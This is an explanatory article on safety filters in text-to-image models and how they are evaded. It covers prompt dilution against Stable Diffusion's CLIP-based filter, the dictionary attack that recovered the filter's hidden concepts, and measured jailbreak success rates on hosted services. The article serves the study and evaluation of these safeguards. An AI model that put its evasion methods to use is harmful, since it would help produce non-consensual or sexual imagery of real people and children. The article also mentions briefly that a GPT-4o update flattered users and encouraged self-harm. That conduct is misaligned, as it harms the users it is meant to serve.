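# Safety filters in openly released image generators: how well they hold, and how much misuse is acceptable

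## What are safety filters in image generators, and what changes when the model is openly released?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many current models also edit photographs the user supplies. Safety filters are programs that run alongside the model and block prohibited requests or pictures. Developers usually combine them with other safeguards, such as screening the training data or suspending accounts.

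How well these safeguards work depends heavily on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its operator's server, so users can only send requests and receive images. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model draws), run them on their own computer and alter them.

In April 2022, OpenAI made its image generator DALL-E 2 available through its own servers, where it checked prompts and pictures and had a system for suspending suspicious users. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a download, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools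 for making them. Filters were not the only difference between the two generators, because OpenAI had also screened sexual images out of its training data, while Stability AI trained on web data that still contained a substantial amount of them.

Sexual images of real people and of children make up most of the documented harm. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and Roberts, 2024), a report for the US standards agency NIST, includes digital depictions of any identifiable person's intimate body parts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images, and avoids the phrase "deepfake pornography" because it falsely implies consent. Sexual images of children are called child sexual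 abuse material (CSAM), which includes material made with AI.

### From prompt to picture

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stable Diffusion makes an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of prompts with similar meanings. The program then fills a grid with random numbers, or noise. A neural network estimates how much of the grid is noise, the program subtracts some of that estimate, and these two steps repeat a fixed number of times. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into pixels. The grid is a compressed representation of the image, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

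If zₜ is the grid with t steps still to go, each step computes

zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ zₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε(zₜ, t, e) ]

Here e is the embedding of the prompt, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and αₜ and ᾱₜ are constants, fixed in advance, that set how much of the estimate to remove. The prompt therefore influences every step. Each run also starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a prompt that yields a harmless picture on one attempt may yield a prohibited one on the next.

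Newer open-weight models keep this arrangement but replace its parts. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both text and images, to process the prompt. Some developers also add a stage before generation. In *Lens* (2026), a component turns a vague request into a detailed prompt, so a text filter can check both what the user typed and what the generator receives.

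Editing uses much of the same machinery as generation, with a photograph as an extra input. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), an open model, switches from generation to editing when given a reference image. *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) explains that in Qwen-Image-Edit, the network receives the compressed photograph beside the noisy grid, and the text reader processes the instruction together with the photograph. Other techniques include inpainting, which regenerates a chosen region of a picture, and outpainting, which extends the picture beyond its border.

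Editing matters a great deal for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because the photograph supplies the likeness, so the person need not appear in the model's training data. Kamachee and colleagues report that a personalisation method from September 2022 needed three to five pictures of someone. Ding and colleagues describe current tools that need one picture and a few minutes.

### Five places for a safeguard

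The earliest place to filter is the training data. A developer can remove sexual or abusive images before training starts, but automatic screening misses some. NIST points to LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images that still contained real CSAM after its makers tried to remove explicit material. Even after removing all CSAM, a model can still combine children from innocent pictures with nudity from pictures of adults.

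In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied the removal of all images of children from a model's training data. They used a picture of a child wearing glasses as an ethical stand-in for child sexual abuse material. When the screening missed even a small percentage of the child images, users needed only a few more queries to get that picture than with an unscreened model. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods give limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues rate data screening higher because a user must train the missing ability back into the model before it can produce such images.

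A developer can also change the weights after the main training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can steer a model away from unsafe pictures. Concept removal, also called unlearning or erasure, aims to leave the model unable to draw a given kind of image. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which proposes one such method, argues for changing the weights because protection in an open-weight model has to lie in the part that users still run after release.

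A prompt filter checks the user's text before the model generates an image. The simplest kind is a list of banned words. Others use a trained classifier, or compare the prompt's embedding with those of prohibited concepts and block the request if they are too similar. An editing service also has to check the uploaded photograph, both on its own and together with the prompt, because an ordinary photograph and a mild-sounding instruction can result in a prohibited edit.

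An output filter examines the finished picture and withholds it if a classifier scores it as prohibited. NIST notes that developers have published little about how they train these classifiers. *InGuard* (2026) describes a newer system that falls between the two types of filter. It screens the prompt and then inspects the half-finished grid, and stopping a request at that point saves at least half of the denoising steps.

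Finally, an operator can act on the user's account. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, describes how an operator can flag a user who keeps triggering a filter, then warn the user, restrict access or impose a ban. Monitoring also helps the operator find new forms of misuse that the filters miss, but it reduces users' privacy.

### What survives a download

Once a model is openly released, the developer can no longer monitor accounts, because it doesn't receive the requests. Prompt and output filters may come with the model, but they run on the user's machine and under the user's control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them valuable to include but trivial to disable. Users can also disable a guardrail like InGuard, because it doesn't change the model's own parameters.

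Safeguards made by screening the training data or changing the weights remain in the model when someone downloads it. They are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

A developer who openly releases a model also loses the ability to recall it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight language model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer who discovers a flaw in an open-weight image generator can publish a better version and stop distributing the old one, but existing copies keep working.

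### Three kinds of user

Whether a safeguard works depends on what the user is willing to do. Some users make a request in ordinary words and give up when a filter blocks it. Others rephrase the request and try again, sometimes with a program that searches for wordings, but they change only the input. A third group alters the model or the software around it.

A hosted service deals almost entirely with plain askers and persistent prompters, because users cannot access the weights. (Some operators sell access to fine-tuning, which lets users modify the model under supervision.) Every failed attempt leaves a record that can lead the operator to close the user's account. On a private copy, a persistent prompter has unlimited tries and nobody monitoring them, but little reason to keep rewording prompts when switching off the filter is easier.

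Testing a filter with clever prompts is useful when the model runs on a provider's server, but much less so when the same model runs on a user's laptop. Even there, a filter spares ordinary users images they didn't want and stops people who aren't interested in changing the software.

These kinds of conduct are a poor guide to a person's skill. Someone who downloads a model that another person has already altered can type plain requests without being blocked.

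### From developer to app

Kamachee and colleagues describe how that happens. Developers publish a model on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Modifiers download it, specialise it and upload the result, which others may modify again. Operators of consumer apps then build a simple interface on top. Many modifications are low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which are small add-on files that adjust a model without replacing it. Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024, for all kinds of purposes.

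The chain ends with "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 of them in the Apple and Google app stores. Their customers are technically plain askers, and one modifier's work can serve any number of them.

The chain starts with only a few developers and sharing platforms, so Kamachee and colleagues treat them as the places where intervention matters most. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of one anonymous forum, found that two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Wan, accounted for most of the open-source activity there. It also calls for developers to add stronger safeguards before release. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology behind AI-made NCII, of which only three (datasets, models and interfaces) are used to create images. The others include search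 engines and payment processors. They also point out that several US state laws criminalise "creation" without making clear who along this chain is the creator.

### Open does not mean unfiltered

A company can run an open-weight model with filters on its own server, so that visitors to its website use it as a hosted model. Some developers require such filters. The repository for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an open-weight generator, contains filters for both input and output, and the non-commercial licence requires users to apply filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying businesses to maintain content filtering. Kamachee and colleagues regard usage terms for open weights as effectively unenforceable. That is surely right for a private user at home, but a business with a public website can at least be found. NIST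 observes that open packages include prompt filters less often than hosted services do.

Hosting a model does not by itself prevent misuse. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Kamachee and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of what happens when an operator's controls are too weak. But the operator of a hosted model can tighten those controls for everyone on the same day.

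### Errors, and who decides about them

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request or image, and a false negative when it lets a prohibited one through. Both errors are hard to avoid with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because the offence depends on consent, which, as NIST notes, is not usually visible in the picture. Filters have to rely on signs such as nudity or a recognisable face instead.

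Researchers usually report failures as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, prompts or images that count as getting past the safeguards. The rate means little unless the reader knows which of these was counted and how the results were judged. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports automatically labelled results for prompts that the company designed to produce violating images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture being shown. The success rate is therefore about 1% of all prompts, or nearly 5% if one excludes those that produced a safe picture. OpenAI warns that the results do not describe ordinary traffic. They also do not give the chance that a person who tries fifty prompts will succeed at least once.

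Safeguards that let through fewer unsafe images tend to block more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, compares the company's filters alone with filters plus refusals by the chat model, using conversations from testers who had tried to break the system. It reports that adding the refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

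Whether that trade-off was worthwhile is not a technical question. It raises the central questions about these filters: what share of misuse they stop, how much they burden everyone else, and who may decide that the misuse that continues despite every safeguard is tolerable. For a hosted model, the operator decides and can change its mind. OpenAI's head of model behaviour announced one such change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. The developer of an open-weight model decides once, at release. After that, each platform, app operator and owner of a copy decides separately which safeguards to keep.

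## How did the safety filter shipped with Stable Diffusion work, and why did it fail?

The output filter in Stable Diffusion version 1.4 replaced any picture it classified as prohibited with a black image. Its code was public, but its makers published no documentation and no readable list of what it blocked. Within two months of the August 2022 release, Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how the filter operated and what it blocked. Their paper, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), showed that the filter checked only for sexual content, and that users could often get sexual pictures past it by adding unrelated detail to the scene.

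Because users could switch the filter off, its accuracy mattered mainly to people who chose to keep it. Stability AI seems to have designed it for them. The company's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a classifier, included by default, that removes images the user may not want and that users can readily adjust. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the warning that accompanied a black image, which suggested trying again with a different prompt or seed (the number that sets the starting noise). This advice is useful to someone who got a nude by accident but does little to stop someone who wanted one.

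### How the filter judged a picture

The filter relied on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained together. One turns images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and the other does the same for text. A picture and its caption receive similar embeddings, which makes it possible to compare a picture with a word. The filter's makers chose 17 words or short phrases for prohibited content and stored their text embeddings. Whenever Stable Diffusion finished a picture, the filter ran it through the image network and compared the resulting 768-number embedding with each of the 17.

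The measure of likeness was cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture and a fitting caption usually score far below 1, so the thresholds were low, between 0.18 and 0.22 depending on the concept. The filter blocked a picture if its similarity to any one concept exceeded that concept's threshold.

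Three further concepts, all describing children, worked differently. A match with one of them did not block the picture, but it lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so the filter was stricter about nudity when a picture seemed to show a child. If sᵢ is the picture's similarity to concept i and τᵢ is that concept's threshold, the filter blocked the picture when

sᵢ > τᵢ − δ for at least one i,

where δ was 0.01 after a match with a child concept and 0 otherwise. Developers could also raise δ for every picture. A comment in the code, which Boykis quotes, warns that a higher value makes the filter stronger but blocks more harmless images.

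### Why unrelated detail weakened it

Rando and colleagues call their method of evading the filter "prompt dilution." The user asks for a prohibited subject as part of a larger scene instead of alone. The extra words worked by changing the picture, since the filter never received the prompt. The embedding of a crowded picture reflects everything in it.

A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a picture's embedding has only two parts: an amount a in the direction of the prohibited concept, and an amount b at right angles to it, standing for everything unrelated. The similarity is then

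a / √(a² + b²)

In the table, a stays at 1 while b increases. The third column is closer to the real filter because a picture of the prohibited subject alone scores 0.25 there instead of 1. The numbers are illustrative except for the 0.19 threshold, which the filter used for nine of its 17 concepts.

| Unrelated detail (b) | Similarity, starting from 1 | Similarity, starting from 0.25 | Result at a threshold of 0.19 |
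|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | blocked |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | shown |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.11 | shown |

The prohibited part is the same size in every row of the table. Real embeddings do not divide so neatly, and the loss varies from picture to picture, but the calculation shows the flaw in the design. The filter used cosine similarity, which measures how much of a picture's content resembles a concept, to enforce a ban that depends on whether the picture contains any explicit content. The stricter setting for children moved each threshold by only 0.01, while the first step of dilution in the table lowers the score by 0.07. Rando and colleagues suspected that dilution would work against the stricter setting too, but left this as a hypothesis.

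They did try the method on adult nudity. One simple prompt that placed the nudity in a street scene produced explicit pictures that got past the filter around 50% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because they don't say how many attempts they made or describe an independent judge. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one such picture 97% of the time.

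Rando and colleagues suggest that a filter could split the picture into its components and check each one, or that its makers could retrain CLIP to give explicit content more weight. They also suggest adding a prompt filter to make evasion harder. Checking components most directly addresses the problem in the table, because a small region contains little unrelated detail, but each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

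Better classifiers still have this weakness. Xie, Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 "not safe for work" (NSFW) images for *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) to study how harmless surroundings affect detection. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which are general-purpose models and don't rely on a short list of concepts, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The researchers built the collection to expose such failures, so these are not miss rates for ordinary traffic.

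### What was on the hidden list

The filter's files contained the embeddings of the prohibited concepts but not the words for them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a method for finding a password from its scrambled form. They ran common English words and lists of offensive terms through the same text network and looked for matching embeddings. The search took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. It recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two.

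After publishing the paper, the researchers learned that LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training images, had the plain list in a public repository, but nobody had connected it with the filter. The list confirmed their results and corrected one of their two inexact guesses. A concept they had taken to mean a naked person of any age referred specifically to a child.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did not cover violence or gore. Rando and colleagues found that it let through violent pictures even when they showed children. Detecting a child only made the filter stricter about the 17 sexual concepts.

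The filter also did not check who was in a picture. Rando and colleagues could make realistic images of public figures in absurd situations, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL-E at the time. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), this meant the filter might block a nude picture of a real person because of the nudity, but it was no stricter than it would be for a fictional person.

This narrow scope helps explain some of the filter's worst results. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open project to find harmful outputs of image generators, reports that the filter flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. Those images included violence and harmful stereotypes, which the filter was never built to detect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?* that the filter also missed pictures in which ordinary objects subtly form offensive words. They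 propose an extension that catches such text without further training.

### How accurate was it on sexual images?

The filter was better at detecting sexual images, its intended target, than these results suggest. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sexual images from a collection of about 10,000 pictures that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that were really unsafe with the share of unsafe images that were flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. The filter scored 0.785, ahead of the three other conventional classifiers that covered sexual content (0.624 to 0.757) and behind GPT-4V (0.847), a much larger and slower model.

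The Stable Diffusion filter did less well on AI-made images, which it was meant to check, than on real photographs, scoring 0.727 against 0.833. A classifier trained on AI-made images scored 0.815 on them. Among the AI-made images that the Stable Diffusion filter and two others missed, Qu and colleagues found many nudes in an artistic style and many grids of smaller pictures. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about what was unsafe, so the labels were open to dispute.

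The filter also blocked pictures that were not explicit, including Boykis's picture of dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. CLIP had placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". Fifteen pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast shows that a chance association in CLIP could determine whether the filter blocked a picture.

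Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, used the definitions of 26,204 nouns as prompts and made ten pictures for each. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. This is not a false positive rate, because some of the nouns were sexual. Stöckl found that the filter mistakenly blocked pictures of a system clock and missed some of the pictures for a sexual term.

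Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran the filter on ordinary photographs to measure false positives. It flagged 1.1% of the photographs without people, and 1.2% and 4.7% of those in two collections with people. Sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts triggered the filter, presumably because their shapes brought the picture close to one of its 17 concepts. Matching any one concept was enough to block a picture, so there were many opportunities for false positives.

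In the collection with the higher rate, the filter flagged 9.1% of photographs of children and 4.0% of photographs of adults. Leu and colleagues say the reason is unclear, though many of the flagged pictures showed babies undressed or in nappies. The filter's lower thresholds for pictures resembling children probably also contributed. Leu and colleagues do not mention these thresholds when they describe the filter, and they say nobody had revealed the 17 concepts, although Rando and colleagues had published both in 2022.

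False positives also limited the filter's use in research. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a 2023 paper on reducing inappropriate images, rejected the filter as a measuring tool because it flagged too many harmless images.

### Did secrecy help?

The maintainers gave two reasons for hiding the filter's list of concepts. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the researchers who had integrated the model at Hugging Face, the maintainers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed text for the model's page explaining that the concepts were hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

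The second reason is weak for a filter that people can download. Anyone who wanted the secret list of concepts could recover it with about a minute of computing. Users could also evade the filter without the list, either through dilution or, if they controlled the software, by skipping the check.

Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users explicit words is a valid aim, but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. The maintainers could have met that aim without secrecy by stating that the filter covers nudity and sex but not violence, and putting the full list behind a warning. In the discussion of natolambert's text, one user asked for broad hints like these so that people could tell what the filter would block and whether it was hiding too much, but a maintainer had already merged the text without them.

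A long-standing principle in computer security is that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Rando and colleagues therefore want developers to publish what their filters cover and keep a public record of known failures. They also ask for a formal security policy and a contact to whom outsiders can report new problems.

The comparison with security is limited because an encryption method can be public while each user keeps a secret key, but an open filter has no key. Documentation could not have stopped the person running this filter from bypassing it, but it could have helped people who wanted the filter to work. An app developer who knew that it ignored violence could have added a second classifier, and Leu and colleagues could have tested whether the child rule explained their results. A reporting channel helps the same people, provided that they install the corrected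 version.

Rando and colleagues make the same recommendations for hosted models, where the case for them is less clear. Users have to find a hosted filter's limits by trial and error, and each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice. Publishing the exact rules would spare users some of that work. But secrecy can hide censorship, and outsiders cannot check a hosted filter's code. Publishing the categories and known weaknesses, but not the thresholds, would address much of that concern while giving less help to people trying to evade the filter.

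The filter has remained poorly documented. By mid-2025, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, a page meant to describe the model's purpose and limits, still had "More information needed" under most headings, including training data and testing. Stability AI says on its safety page, *Stable Safety*, that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". With this filter, they could read the code but had to guess which words it checked images against.

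Rando and colleagues also doubted that any output filter was the best use of effort. They thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse, though they did not test this. They also noted that the developers had added the filter only three days before the public release.

### Where the filter is still in use

The filter has stayed in use longer than the model it came with. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used image-generation library, still listed a version of Stable Diffusion that requires a variant of the filter by default. Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir, includes its own version. RunComfy's *ComfyUI-safety-checker* describes an optional add-on for ComfyUI, a program for running image models. The add-on uses the original filter and lets the user set its sensitivity.

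Some developers have added the filter to their own services. In May 2024, rickstaa built it into Livepeer's tools for generating and editing images and switched it on by default (*feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*). The hosting company Replicate offers it as a separate service for checking images, but the filter's page showed only 576 runs in July 2026. Researchers also continue to attack it. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) tested an automated evasion method on six detectors, including this one.

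These examples show that the filter is available, but not how many people leave it on. People may have good reason to leave it on, because models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 occasionally produce sexual images that nobody asked for, according to the documentation of InvokeAI, another program for running image models.

Replicate takes a similar view of the checkers it runs with newer models, though it doesn't say whether they use the same method. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the checkers are meant to protect users but sometimes flag safe pictures. Replicate keeps them on for people who generate images through its website, but developers who connect their own software can turn them off and use another filter instead.

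## How often do users get past filters by wording alone?

Published success rates for getting past image filters by wording alone range from zero to 100%. The highest figures come from lightly protected models such as Stable Diffusion, or from automatic judges that make many mistakes. In *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), people checked the pictures, and the strongest method tested got explicit nudity out of three leading hosted services with 3% to 13% of its prompts. Those rates are low for a single prompt, but users can try more than one.

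### Why prompt filters leak

A prompt filter and an image generator are separate models that process the same text. The filter classifies it as allowed or prohibited, while the generator turns it into an image. Some prompts therefore pass the filter and still produce a prohibited image.

For prompt filters that compare embeddings, Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the user looks for a prompt x such that

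s(x) ≤ τ, and the picture made from x shows the prohibited subject.

The filter blocks a prompt when its highest similarity to any concept on the filter's list is above a threshold. A small change in wording can bring that similarity just below the threshold while barely changing the meaning. There are endless ways to express the same meaning, and the filter's makers can test only some of them.

Getting past the prompt filter is only part of the task. The generator must still draw the prohibited subject, and the output filter must miss it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

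p = a × b × c

where a is the chance that the prompt filter lets the text through, b is the chance that the resulting picture is prohibited, and c is the chance that the output filter lets that picture through. With illustrative values of 60%, 30% and 10%, p is 1.8%. Wording vague enough to raise a can lower b, because the generator loses the meaning too. (Unrelated detail, which weakened Stable Diffusion's own filter, raises c.) A researcher who measures only a can report a high bypass rate for an attack that yields very few prohibited pictures.

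Attacks fall into three broad families. In plain rewording, a person rewrites the request by hand in ordinary language. In automated search, a program tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work. In optimisation with access to the model, a program uses the internal numbers of the target, or of a similar model, to calculate which text will work.

### What plain rewording achieves

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested five styles of plain rewording on an early version of Stable Diffusion (1.4 in the text, 1.5 in the table). They adapted prompts about nudity, violence and other restricted subjects from an existing collection and generated four images from each. A prompt counted as successful if at least one image got past the safeguards and showed restricted content.

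The best style succeeded with 71.5% of prompts, compared with 86.6% for the best optimised attack and 37.9% for SneakyPrompt, an automated search. The other four styles succeeded with roughly 46% to 54% of prompts. (Those figures are recalculated from the paper's detailed scores, because its printed averages for these styles do not match them.) A person with no technical skill can therefore come fairly close to the best software's success rate against an old and lightly protected model.

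Mustafa and colleagues then tried the same styles on Gemini, Grok, Sora and Qwen, with 150 attempts per style on each system. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 74.47%" is one classifier's score for the most successful style on Stable Diffusion, not a result from any of these four systems.

These rates depend on what the researchers counted as restricted content. For the Stable Diffusion tests, they averaged the results of three automatic classifiers. A classifier that mistakes harmless pictures for nudes inflates the success rate, and one that misses nudes lowers it. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of existing checkers and informal inspection may not match human judgement or companies' rules.

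Plain rewording sometimes works on current hosted services. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained such images from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them, and that the same approach had worked on ChatGPT. But we can't calculate a success rate from one working prompt, because we don't know how many others failed.

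### Can automatic judges be trusted?

Before measuring any attacks, Kharlapenko and colleagues checked the automatic judges that earlier researchers had used. They collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images and counted an image as a violation only if the annotators called it explicit, leaving out borderline cases. They then compared these labels with the judges' verdicts.

The table gives their results for nudity on two hosted services. Precision is the share of pictures flagged by the judge that people also called explicit. Recall is the share of explicit pictures that the judge flagged.

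| Automatic judge | DALL·E 3: precision | DALL·E 3: recall | Leonardo.ai: precision | Leonardo.ai: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 88% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 60% | 11% | 81% | 73% |
| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 58% | 87% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with strict written criteria | 67% | 70% | 87% | 76% |

NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter missed about nine in ten explicit pictures from DALL·E 3. InternVL2, a general vision-language model, found most of them, but about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were not explicit. All three did better on Leonardo.ai, where the attack succeeded far more often. DALL·E 3 is stricter and had probably already removed the obvious nudes, leaving pictures that are harder to classify. Explicit pictures also made up a smaller share of the DALL·E 3 sample (28%, against 53% for Leonardo.ai), which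 by itself lowers precision.

Gemini's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Gemini's scores to choose many of the pictures for human labelling and took extra ones with high scores, so the sample may contain too few of the violations that Gemini missed. The human labels are also open to dispute, because they came from the research team and the annotators agreed only moderately about nudity and less about violence, self-injury and hate.

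Mustafa and colleagues used three judges, two of which are in the table: Stable Diffusion's filter and Q16. Q16's false alarms would raise a measured success rate, while the filter's misses would lower it. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not rerun the plain rewordings or label pictures from early Stable Diffusion, so the size of the error in those cases is unknown. The 71.5% rate for early Stable Diffusion may be roughly right, since its filter was fairly accurate on ordinary sexual images. The rates of 49% to 74% on hosted services call for much more caution.

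Weak judges cause a further problem when an attack program is trained on their scores, because the program can learn to score well without producing a violation. In one run that Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored, the attack succeeded 100% of the time according to the classifier it was trained against and 0% according to Gemini. In another, the original type of judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successful, while Gemini counted five.

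### Old attacks on current services

Earlier papers reported success rates as high as 31% and 86% on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced several of these attacks, the rates fell to zero or nearly zero. Differences between the judges account for only part of the drop.

SneakyPrompt and two similar methods still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the open models for which their inventors had reported high success rates. On DALL·E 3, none of them produced a violation that people confirmed. Scoring with the methods' own judges also gave 0%, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the difference, and DALL·E 3 was a much harder target.

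A bad judge does explain the apparent success of another automated method, from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*. In the new test on DALL·E 3, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, or 52%, while Gemini found violations in three of 990 attempts, or 0.3%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of pictures. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, or 9%. The few successes also depended on starting prompts written by people. When the researchers substituted simpler ones, the method produced no violations.

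The original reports may still have been accurate at the time, since companies update their filters and wordings that worked one year may fail the next. Kharlapenko and colleagues also lacked some of the original code and prompts, and they describe their reproductions as best effort. For example, the method with the reported 86% had no public code, so they built an approximation.

### What the strongest search achieved

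Their own method, RISE, searches for general approaches that it can reuse in many prompts, whereas most earlier programs reword one prompt at a time. For each of the three main services, the researchers used 2,500 image requests for the search and another 1,500 for the five best approaches. Each prompt produced three pictures and counted as successful if people confirmed that at least one was explicit.

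| Hosted service | Success during the search | Success with the best approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% of prompts | 13.3% of prompts |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not tested |

Human checking mattered even with the better judge. Gemini alone would have put the DALL·E 3 figure at 24.4%.

The often-quoted maximum of 13% applies only to nudity on the first three services. Leonardo.ai's filter was far weaker, and other kinds of content were often easier to obtain. The estimated success rate was 47% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 and 33% for hateful images on DALL·E 3. The estimates for these categories are rougher because the researchers multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's judgments by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample, instead of having people check every flagged picture.

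Kharlapenko and colleagues work for White Circle, whose *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises stress tests and protective filters for image generators. The company benefits commercially if leading services' filters appear to fail and rival testing methods appear to miss the failures, and its own staff labelled the pictures. The researchers compared Gemini's judgments with those of six other models, which agreed with it on 75% to 84% of 582 images. This makes it less likely that RISE merely exploited a quirk of Gemini, but it does not replace labels from people outside the company.

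OpenAI's own tests give similar figures. The company reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0, from the same generation as GPT-Image-2, showed a prohibited sexual picture for 2.07% of prompts designed to produce one. The two models in the next release did so for 0.52% and 1.04%, although OpenAI says that none of its reductions in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. These tests used automatic labels and a fixed set of prompts. A search that adapts to the filter should get past it more often, so the 3.3% from RISE is not surprising.

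### What a stricter threshold does

Hosted services keep their filters secret, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore built their own test system, running FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open-weight model, behind OpenAI's moderation classifier. The classifier scored each prompt and picture for sexual content. In the main comparison, they changed only the score at which the output filter blocked a picture.

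With the filter's threshold set to a permissive 0.85, the trained attack programs produced violations in 2.9% to 13% of pictures, as judged by Gemini. At a strict threshold of 0.05, the rate was 0% for every program. Training the programs against the strict filter from the start did not help, because they had almost no successes to learn from. In the collection of training examples for one program, 1,444 requests at the permissive setting produced 51 violations, while 1,550 at the strict setting produced three.

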